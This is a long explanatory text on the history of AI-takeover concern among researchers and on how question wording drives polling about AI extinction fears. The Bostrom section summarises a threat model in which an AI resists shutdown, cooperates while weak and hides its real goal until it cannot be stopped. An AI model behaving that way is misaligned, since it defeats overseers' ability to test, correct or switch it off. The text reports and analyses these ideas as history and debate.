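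The group listed dangers that would be familiar today: people might lose control of systems too complex to understand, "political megalomaniacs" might use machine intelligence, and countries might compete over it without restraint. Some proposed remedies were technical, such as programs that help people understand other programs. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in *Nature*, Michie (1973) described city dwellers coming to depend on automated networks for electricity, police and banking that nobody fully understood or controlled. However, in their signed conclusion, the participants called for no action and said machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

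Michie gave participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days, asking when computers would show intelligence close to that of adult humans, on a scale from five to fifty years. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced, atrophy or stay unaffected, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Michie also reported answers from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, who had received the survey in 1972.

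About half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents nevertheless expected machine intelligence to enhance human culture. Few expected machines with human-level intelligence in less than twenty years. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, respondents split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and longer.

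Michie did not report how he had chosen the 67, how many people had declined to take part, or how many of the 67 had skipped the takeover question. None of the three answers he reported suited somebody who thought a takeover possible but unlikely, who had to choose between "negligible" and "substantial". "Takeover" had no definition or date, so the answers cannot be turned into a p(doom).

Even so, the survey and the meeting show that the field did consider the matter, contrary to a common claim. Powell found that McCarthy attended the meeting as an expert speaker, though he thought it too soon to speculate. Margaret Boden, a historian of AI, wrote that he had refused to join for that reason. To keep the discussion going, Michie then asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold a second conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He could not secure the money or the participants.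 His main correspondent on the subject was Balfour, the only member of the group from outside the field.

### Why the subject stayed marginal

Computers of the time could do very little. In his *Nature* article, Michie described a toy problem in which a blind robot must move a red object between two places using only three actions: "pickup", "letgo" and "go". When researchers expressed this problem in formal logic, the computer needed rules for everything that each action left unchanged, which made automatic reasoning impractical. Michie remarked that walking to the tobacconist and back was much harder for a machine than flying to the Moon, because anything might happen on the stairs or in the street. Researchers who worked on such problems had little reason to expect a takeover soon, even if they believed, as McCarthy did, that machines could probably surpass people in every way.

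They also had to defend their funding. The British government's research council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and he recommended moving money from robots to industrial and biomedical applications. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, recalled the "AI winter" that followed in Britain. In 1971 Michie planned a conference on threats from AI, with "social responsibility" in its title. By the time it met, he knew what Lighthill was going to recommend, the title had changed to refer to "social implications", and the agenda covered benefits about as much as risks. Powell concludes that fear for their funding was one reason the participants called the discussion premature. The timing is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it. McCarthy gave a different reason for waiting, that AI itself would help people understand the consequences of different policies.

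Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT and the most prominent critic inside the field, worried about how people would use computers and how relying on them would affect people. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that some decisions, such as a judge's, require human judgment and should not be left to computers even if computers could make them. He also feared that governments would use speech recognition to eavesdrop on their citizens. Michie accused him of demagogy, and McCarthy also attacked the book. Both sides worried about programs that nobody understands, but they were arguing about whether computers were good for society and hardly discussed superintelligence.

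That left the subject largely to novelists. Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, did the most to spread Good's argument. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. Vinge argued that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards, and he called the turning point the "singularity". Chalmers suggests that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off, and that they left it to internet forums and popular books, which made it even easier for other academics to ignore.

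### A magazine essay and a small institute

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, while genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics require mainly knowledge. Because the products of these newer technologies might also copy themselves, he wrote, a small group could one day cause destruction on a scale that once required a state. He also feared that intelligent robots would displace humans altogether, and he proposed giving up research that was too dangerous. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, replied that Joy had left out the laws, institutions and public resistance that shape technologies. The essay reached a large audience because a successful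 engineer had written it, but Joy was not an AI researcher and founded no research programme.

The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20 and without a university degree, founded the first organisation devoted to the problem, the Singularity Institute, with help from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to build superintelligence as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky then concluded that a superintelligence would not be benevolent unless its makers knew how to make it so, and he turned to what he called "friendly AI". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, began from Good's argument and gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The paper had six authors, a large share of the people then working on the question. In 2013 the institute became the Machine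 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had followers online and some wealthy donors, but very few computer science professors paid attention.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, thought the profession should respond and set up a panel to examine anxieties about the long-term future of AI. Its 25 members included Boden, Andrew Ng, who later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, and Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a race across the desert in 2005. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 19 who met in person in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for experiments that combine the DNA of different organisms.

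*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported the results of the panel, which Horvitz had chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Its three groups dealt with loss of control, short-term problems, and ethics and law. The members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They proposed explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term challenges. They also recommended research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

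The interim report mentions "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but does not explain it. It presents loss of control mainly as a concern of laypeople, futurists and science fiction writers, although in 1972 about half of those who answered Michie's question had seen more than a negligible risk. Nobody published a vote, so the size of the sceptical majority is unknown, and Horvitz had chosen the members as leading researchers, not at random. Still, the report is good evidence of what prominent researchers were willing to say together in 2009. Selman later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist.

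### *Superintelligence* and the letter of 2015

Selman said that a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because of progress in machine perception. Earlier programs could reason and plan, but only if somebody gave them a description of their surroundings. Around 2012 neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data, began to recognise images and speech well, and planning programs could then use what they recognised. Researchers had known the core ideas since the 1980s, but many had abandoned them, and few had predicted that far more data and computing power would make them work.

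Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the paperclip example, published *Superintelligence* in 2014 while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, a small research centre at the University of Oxford. The book examined in detail the condition that Good had mentioned only briefly. Bostrom argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, however pointless, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. While such a system is weak, it does best by cooperating, because people could still switch it off. It would reveal its real goal only when they no longer could. Behaving well during testing is therefore weak evidence of safety, and turning off the power, as Turing suggested, works only if the machine has not planned for it.

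Brundage (2015), of Arizona State University, found Bostrom's book clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Elon Musk recommended it and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A few months earlier, Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, had co-signed a newspaper article with a similar warning. The book made the worry more respectable, but AI began to improve quickly at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the change in opinion was due to Bostrom.

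In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, economists and others to a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Horvitz, Selman, Hinton, Bengio, DeepMind's founders and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. Musk then gave the institute $10 million, which funded research grants to 37 teams.

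The letter referred to avoiding "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction. A longer document attached to it discussed loss of control, alongside unemployment, legal liability and autonomous weapons. Because someone could sign to support research on reliable software, the signatures show that safety had become a respectable research subject but are weak evidence of how many signatories feared a catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by six researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, took a similar approach. It argued that accidents were worth studying without invoking extreme scenarios, and used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or hide a mess instead of removing it.

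### Overpopulation on Mars

Many prominent researchers disagreed with Bostrom in public. In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years. The best-known dismissal came in March 2015 from Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at Baidu. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He saw no path from existing programs to machines with minds of their own, and he thought the loss of jobs deserved more attention.

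In an essay of November 2014, Russell had already answered the claims that dangerous AI was far away and that it would have to be malevolent. On timing, he noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. The example shows that an expert's confidence that something is remote gives little assurance that it is. It does not show that AI would advance as suddenly, since experts have also predicted breakthroughs that never came, as Good did for 1978. In a 2019 book, Russell revised Ng's comparison, writing that the right one was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without asking what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

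Russell argued that the danger comes from competent decisions in pursuit of an incomplete objective, and doesn't require malevolence. Suppose a program runs Wiener's bottle factory and its objective counts only bottles. Every litre of water taken from the nearby river adds a little to the score and water left there adds nothing, so the highest-scoring plan drains the river. The more completely a program optimises, the more likely it is to push whatever its makers left out of the objective to an extreme.

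In 2016, Oren Etzioni, another former member of the AAAI panel, cited a poll of leading researchers, most of whom put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and concluded that the experts did not see it as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A researcher could expect it in fifty years and still want to start preparing.

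Some researchers took the danger seriously but continued their work. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, describes a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton at a conference in London. Hinton did not expect human-level machines before 2070 and thought that political systems would use them to terrorise people, a fear closer to Weizenbaum's than to Good's. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

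### The Asilomar principles, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. More than 100 researchers, executives, economists and philosophers attended. They drew up a list of principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of the participants supported. One says that catastrophic or existential risks from AI need planning and precautions in proportion to their expected impact. Another requires strict control of systems that repeatedly improve themselves, the process Good had described. A third advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers later signed the list, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

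In 2009 the AAAI panel had proposed reassuring the public about these same outcomes. The change in eight years is large, but the wording of the principles made them easy to agree with. The principle on existential risk gives no probability, so a researcher who believed the expected impact was close to zero could sign it and do almost nothing. The principles were also voluntary, and no one was responsible for checking whether the laboratories followed them.

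## How question wording changes the share of the public that looks afraid

Since 2023, pollsters have published figures as different as 4% and 73% for the share of people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity, or think it likely. The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks before that poll came out, Politico published one in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025).

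Other pollsters got much lower figures. In a poll for the magazine *The Argument*, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In 2024 the think tank Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the most likely causes of extinction in their own words, and 9% mentioned AI. In April 2023 it had asked Americans to pick a single cause from a list, and 4% picked AI.

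| Poll | Date and sample | What people had to judge | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026, US adults | How concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
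| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 US registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Rethink Priorities, open question | 31 July–2 August 2024, 1,452 British adults | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | 9% named AI |
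| Rethink Priorities, forced choice | April 2023, 2,444 US adults | The single most likely cause of human extinction, from a list | 4% chose AI |

One person could give all six answers without changing her mind. Suppose Ruth, the dental hygienist, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a century, and that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are each somewhat more likely to. She would probably tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned and Politico's pollster that the risk is moderate, so both polls would count her as worried. She would tell Yahoo or *The Argument* that extinction from AI is unlikely. She would leave AI off her list of three causes and pick nuclear war from the fixed list.

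The polls also differ in date and country, and opinion moved between 2023 and 2026, but the figures were far apart even within a single month. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and 44% told the same firm that this was likely. That month, 22% told Rethink Priorities that extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years, 9% thought so for the next ten years, and 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Opinion could hardly have moved that far in a few weeks, so most of the gap must come from the questions.

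### The outcome and the deadline

Polls describe the feared outcome in different words. Quinnipiac's phrase, "could potentially threaten", is so cautious that someone can agree without expecting a single death. "Destroy humanity", used in the Politico and Yahoo polls, is stronger but vague. Some people will take it to mean that everybody dies, and others that civilisation collapses or that people lose what makes them human. "Go extinct" is the least ambiguous.

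Questions about milder outcomes can produce the same headline figures as questions about human extinction. The advocacy group Demand Progress asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether, in the next few years, people could use AI in dangerous ways, such as developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. A respondent thinking only of blackmail could truthfully say yes. The survey found that 63% said yes, the same figure that Politico published a year later for the destruction of humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean harming one person or everyone.

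A condition in a question can change its meaning as much as the outcome does. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who is sure that governments will insist on safeguards could agree and still expect no harm. The poll measured a conditional probability, like a p(doom) that assumes somebody builds superintelligence.

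Questions about extinction also leave out people who fear a permanent loss of human control. In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, ten points more than the share who expected it to destroy humanity. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in ten expected humans to lose control of AI but did not expect it to destroy humanity.

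The deadline matters because even a small yearly risk adds up. If somebody thinks that the chance of extinction is a constant *r* in each year, the chance that it happens within *T* years is

$$P(T) = 1-(1-r)^T$$

A 0.3% yearly chance of extinction adds up to 3% over ten years, 14% over fifty, 26% over a hundred and 78% over five hundred. Someone who believed this would call extinction very unlikely within ten years but likely if the question had no deadline. Rethink Priorities asked the same Americans about two deadlines, and the share who thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely rose from 9% for ten years to 22% for fifty. YouGov's 44% came from a question without a deadline, and Politico also set none when it asked whether AI might *eventually* destroy humanity. YouGov and Rethink Priorities used different answer scales and samples, so the difference between 22% and 44% doesn't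 measure the effect of the deadline alone. The difference between 9% and 22% comes much closer, because the same people answered both questions.

### Concern or likelihood

YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and Rethink Priorities suggested three ways they may have understood the question. They may have reported how probable they thought human extinction was, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. Nearly everyone thinks it would be terrible, so a respondent who took the question in that sense could say "very concerned" and still think the chance is one in a million.

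Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and probability separately. It asked people how much they worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. About 28% worried at least a fair amount, including fewer than 10% who worried a lot. The rest worried only a little or not at all. This question covered every kind of harm from AI, including lost jobs, yet the share who worried at least a fair amount was 18 points lower than the share who had told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race. The two surveys used different samples, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause. Many of the people who told YouGov they were concerned probably didn't worry about AI in their daily lives.

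When YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Technology includes both AI and nuclear weapons, which many more people name as a likely cause of extinction, so anyone who answered by estimating probabilities should be at least as concerned about technology in general as about AI. But the figure was no higher than the 46% who were concerned about AI in April 2023, or the 43% in a June 2025 poll by YouGov (2025). The surveys took place at different times, and the two-point gap with the June 2025 poll is well within the sampling error, but adding nuclear weapons should have raised the figure noticeably. The most likely explanation is that many people answer a concern question by expressing how uneasy the subject makes them.

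A likelihood question avoids this ambiguity, but it has problems of its own.

### Words for probabilities

Few pollsters ask the public for a numerical probability. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. For a respondent at the median, "moderate risk" seems a reasonable description and "likely" does not. That difference in wording helps to explain why Politico reported 63% and *The Argument* 27% in the same year, though *The Argument* polled only registered voters, three months before Coxon's post.

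"Risk" and "likelihood" also differ in ordinary speech. If one patient in twenty dies during an operation, a surgeon will call it high-risk but won't say that the next patient is likely to die. People use "risk" for a combination of how probable an event is and how bad it would be. A question about the risk of human extinction therefore has some of the ambiguity of a question about how concerned people are.

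"Somewhat likely" is looser still. In the Yahoo poll, 61% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would improve but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control. The two shares total 124%, so if everyone answered both items, at least 24% of respondents called both likely. These people may not have thought about the subject and agreed with whatever they read, a well-known habit in surveys. Or they may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean "it could happen", and a person can consistently think that two incompatible futures are both possible. Either way, some of the 53% who said that AI was likely to destroy humanity probably did not expect it to.

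Earlier questions may also have influenced respondents' answers. The Yahoo poll covered the government shutdown, the price of groceries and a new White House ballroom before turning to AI. YouGov then asked respondents whether AI content had ever fooled them and whether they could imagine a romance with a chatbot before asking about AI destroying humanity. Nobody tested what effect these earlier questions had.

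Pollsters also decide whether to offer "unsure" as an answer. When Demand Progress did, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Leaving out the unsure would raise the yes share to 79%. In Quinnipiac's poll, only about 2% did not choose one of the four levels of concern. People without an opinion may have chosen "somewhat concerned" because it sounds like a safe answer to give a stranger.

Some changes in wording shift the results much less than a new outcome, deadline or type of question does. In 2023 YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development, one of which included the opponents' view, and support stayed between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities found 51% support with a version that mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than a thousand and gave the opponents' argument.

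### Rival threats

Quinnipiac, Politico and Yahoo let people rate AI on its own. Other pollsters make respondents choose between threats, and the share who name AI is then much lower. In August 2025 YouGov, which published *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,128 Americans to select up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Robots or AI got 16%, seven weeks after 43% had told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

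Both figures can be right, because asking people to choose among threats shows which one they think is most likely, not how likely they think each one is. If every American thought that nuclear war had a 20% chance of ending humanity and AI a 15% chance, nobody would pick AI as the most likely cause, even though everyone would see a 15% chance that AI would end humanity. When Americans had to choose one threat in 2023, 4% picked AI, 8% picked a pandemic (the next least popular choice) and 42% picked nuclear war. We can learn little from this about how many people considered AI the second or third most likely cause.

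For the open question in Britain, Rethink Priorities gave people three blank spaces instead of a list. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and human reviewers checked the sorting. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). AI got 9%, about the same as natural disasters.

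When YouGov gave British adults a list of threats in 2023, about 17% selected AI. They selected about two threats on average, whereas nearly everyone in the open survey named three. Fewer choices should lower every threat's share, and climate change indeed got only 38%, but AI got almost twice its share in the open survey. Rethink Priorities offered two explanations. People may not think of AI unless somebody mentions it, but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, then feel reassured that it is an acceptable answer when they see it on the list.

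Rethink Priorities' 2023 American survey offers some evidence on whether people hide their worry for fear of looking silly. It asked people for their own view and also had them guess how many other Americans thought that extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, because people who hide an embarrassing opinion may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, while only 9% said they held this view themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their opinion, but people may also overestimate how many others are worried, and the survey could not separate the two explanations.

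A pollster can also ask about extinction alongside other harms from AI. In October 2026 ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of many lost jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Respondents rated each item separately, so they could call both hacking and extinction high risks. But a person who has just called hacking a high risk may give extinction a lower rating to mark it as less probable.

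### One poll, three headlines

The share of the public that looks afraid also depends on which answers the pollster counts as fear. In Politico's poll, 17% said it was almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Politico combined all three groups, but it could equally have counted only the first, or only the first two.

| Answers that count | Share | Margin of error | A headline that would be true |
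|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | ±1.6 points | One American in six is almost certain that AI will destroy humanity |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% | ±2.1 points | More than a third see a significant risk or worse |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | ±2.1 points | Nearly two-thirds see at least a moderate risk |

The margins come from the formula for a simple random sample. For the 63% figure and 2,064 people,

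$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{2064}} = 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points. If Public First, the London company that ran the poll, had questioned another 2,064 people drawn in the same way, chance would typically have moved the result by a point or two. Moving the cut-off changes it by 46 points, more than twenty times the margin of error. Even if the true uncertainty were double the stated one, as the analysis of American state polls suggested, the choice of cut-off would still matter ten times as much.

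A journalist who wanted to calm readers could use the same answers to write that 83% of Americans are not almost certain that AI will destroy humanity. None of these headlines is false, but the fairest report gives the percentage who chose each answer.

News outlets then changed the meaning again. Public First had asked how large the risk was, and 63% saw at least a moderate one. Politico summarized this as 63% saying AI "could destroy humanity one day", which people who see only a tiny risk would also agree with. Common Dreams quoted that summary under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and Landymore (2026) went further with *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But someone can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it.

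The polls of autumn 2026 look much more alike when one counts only the strongest answers. Quinnipiac found 38% who were very concerned, Politico found 37% who saw a significant risk or near-certainty, and ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos found 33% who saw a high risk. The published figures had ranged from 33% to 73%. The three phrases do not mean the same thing and the closeness may be partly luck, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement comes from how many of the milder answers each pollster included.

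### Opt-in panels and random samples

The way pollsters find respondents explains less of the range. Quinnipiac has long dialled telephone numbers at random, and Ipsos recruits the panel it used for ABC and the *Post* from random addresses. YouGov surveys people who have signed up, and Rethink Priorities used Prolific, a website where people answer questionnaires for pay. The two random samples produced 73% and 33%, while the opt-in samples, including Public First's online sample for Politico, produced anything from 4% to 63%. If opt-in panels exaggerated or hid fear on a large scale, their results should be at one end of the range.

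The two kinds of sample are still not equally good. People who answer online questionnaires for money are probably more at ease with computers than other people, which may affect how they feel about AI. Rethink Priorities tried to correct for such differences by estimating how answers varied with characteristics such as age, sex and education, then calculating how a group with the country's true mix of people would have answered. Like ordinary weighting, this cannot correct for anything the researchers did not measure, such as enthusiasm for technology.

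Online polls also attract careless answers. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,523 people and kept 2,444 after excluding those who did not consent, did not finish or failed attention checks. In a YouGov poll in August 2025, 3% of Americans and 6% of those under 30 selected a zombie apocalypse from a list as a likely cause of human extinction. Some were surely joking or clicking at random. A few percentage points of such answers hardly affect a result of 63%, but they could account for much of a result of 4%.

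The published margins are not all calculated in the same way either. CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults in May 2026, by coincidence exactly as many as Public First did in September. CBS News gave a margin of 2.7 points and Public First 2.2. The smaller figure is what the simple formula gives for 2,064 people, and the larger one allows for weighting. A common approximation multiplies the simple margin by

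$$\sqrt{1 + s^2}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights, meaning how much they typically differ from their average of one. In YouGov's August 2025 survey *s* was 0.851, because some people counted for a twentieth of a person and others for more than five. The factor is then 1.31, and the simple margin of 2.9 points for 1,128 people becomes 3.8, which is the margin YouGov published.

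Random samples also need weighting, which widens their margins of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania published a margin of 5 points for one group of 652 people on its random panel, where the simple formula gives 3.8. The margin in YouGov's opt-in survey widened by nearly the same proportion, although only the random panel meets the conditions for using the formula.

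### How to read a figure

A reader who meets a new percentage can test it in a few minutes, provided the pollster has published the questionnaire.

1. Find the question and the full list of answers, and check which answers the headline combines. If the pollster has not published them, the figure is of little use.
2. Ask what the least worried person in the counted group might believe. If someone with a p(doom) of 1% could honestly give a counted answer, the figure does not show how many people expect a catastrophe.
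3. Look for a deadline, for an "if", and for outcomes that humanity would survive.
4. Read a choice among several threats as a ranking. It cannot show how many people think AI dangerous.
5. Look for a trend only in answers to the same question from the same pollster. Two figures from different questions can differ by forty points while opinion stands still.
6. Check who paid. An advocacy group's poll may be honest work, but the group chose which questions to ask and which results to announce.
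7. Use the margin of error last. It matters when two answers to the same question are a few points apart, and hardly at all when the questions differ.

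## How public concern has changed and who holds it

Wording alone can change a poll's result so much that only a question repeated in the same words can show whether the public has become more afraid of AI. Such long-run data is rare because most surveys cover only one point in time, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The best series come from the United States.

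### From 2015 to the arrival of ChatGPT

In 2015, 44% of Americans polled by Monmouth University were very or somewhat worried that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. By January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the share had risen to 55%. Two polls can't show whether concern rose gradually over those eight years or mostly after ChatGPT's release.

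Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018, between the two Monmouth polls. They asked what effect machines would have once the machines could do almost all economically important work better than a typical human. On a scale from extremely good to extremely bad, 12% chose the worst answer, which mentioned possible human extinction, and 5% chose the best. One survey can't show a trend, but this one shows that some Americans already accepted the idea of an AI catastrophe four years before ChatGPT, at least when a questionnaire suggested it.

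Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center, an American institute that recruits its panel from random addresses, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
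|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The 2021 figure is not strictly comparable with the others because that year's question began with a short description of AI as programs that learn tasks humans typically do (Pew Research Center, 2026, footnote). This hardly matters for the trend, since the December 2022 survey used today's wording and found almost the same share.

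The whole increase came in less than eight months. When Pew surveyed people in December 2022, ChatGPT had been public for about two weeks. By August 2023, GPT-4 had come out, and Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the main laboratories had issued warnings. Because the products and warnings arrived together, the series can't separate their effects. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, with a margin of error of 1.8 points in 2026.

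The overall share of Americans who are wary of AI held steady between 2023 and 2026 as opposite changes in two age groups offset each other. The share rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. In 2023 a 60-year-old was much more likely to be wary of AI than a 25-year-old, but by 2026 the 25-year-old was somewhat more likely to be.

Pew measures general unease about AI. A respondent who is "more concerned than excited" about AI in daily life may be thinking of faked videos, chatbots in schools or her own salary. In the same June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. The Pew series therefore describes the mood in which people hear about AI catastrophe, but gives little indication of how many believe in it.

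### Fear of extinction fell and came back

YouGov has asked more regularly about extinction itself, in a question on how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In the first poll, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), dated 3 April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned, 19% very and 27% somewhat.

That figure could have been too high, because YouGov had quoted a warning of "profound risks" just before it asked about extinction. The warning came from more than 1,000 technology leaders who had called days earlier for a pause in some AI development. After criticism on social media, YouGov ran a second poll later that month and asked about a pause after the question on extinction. Respondents first judged how likely humanity was to end from any cause, and those who thought that AI could not possibly end it skipped the question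 about concern. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions evidently made little difference, at least that month.

By November 2023 YouGov found 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% in a survey that ran from 27 November to 3 December 2024. The figure then rose again, and by spring 2026 it had almost returned to its starting point (YouGov, 2026). From late 2024 YouGov also reported how many people expected AI to affect society negatively.

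| Survey | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

The dip is unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for its 2026 sample of 1,099, after allowing for weighting, and the margin for a change between two surveys of that size is about 5.4 points. The ten-point fall from April 2023 and the nine-point rise to April 2026 are both well above that. The two-point difference between June 2025 and April 2026 is within the margin, so fear of extinction may have stopped rising a year before Coxon resigned.

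The share of people who were "very concerned" has changed least. It was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026. The share with no opinion rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in April 2026. Among people who had an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023 and 54% in April 2026.

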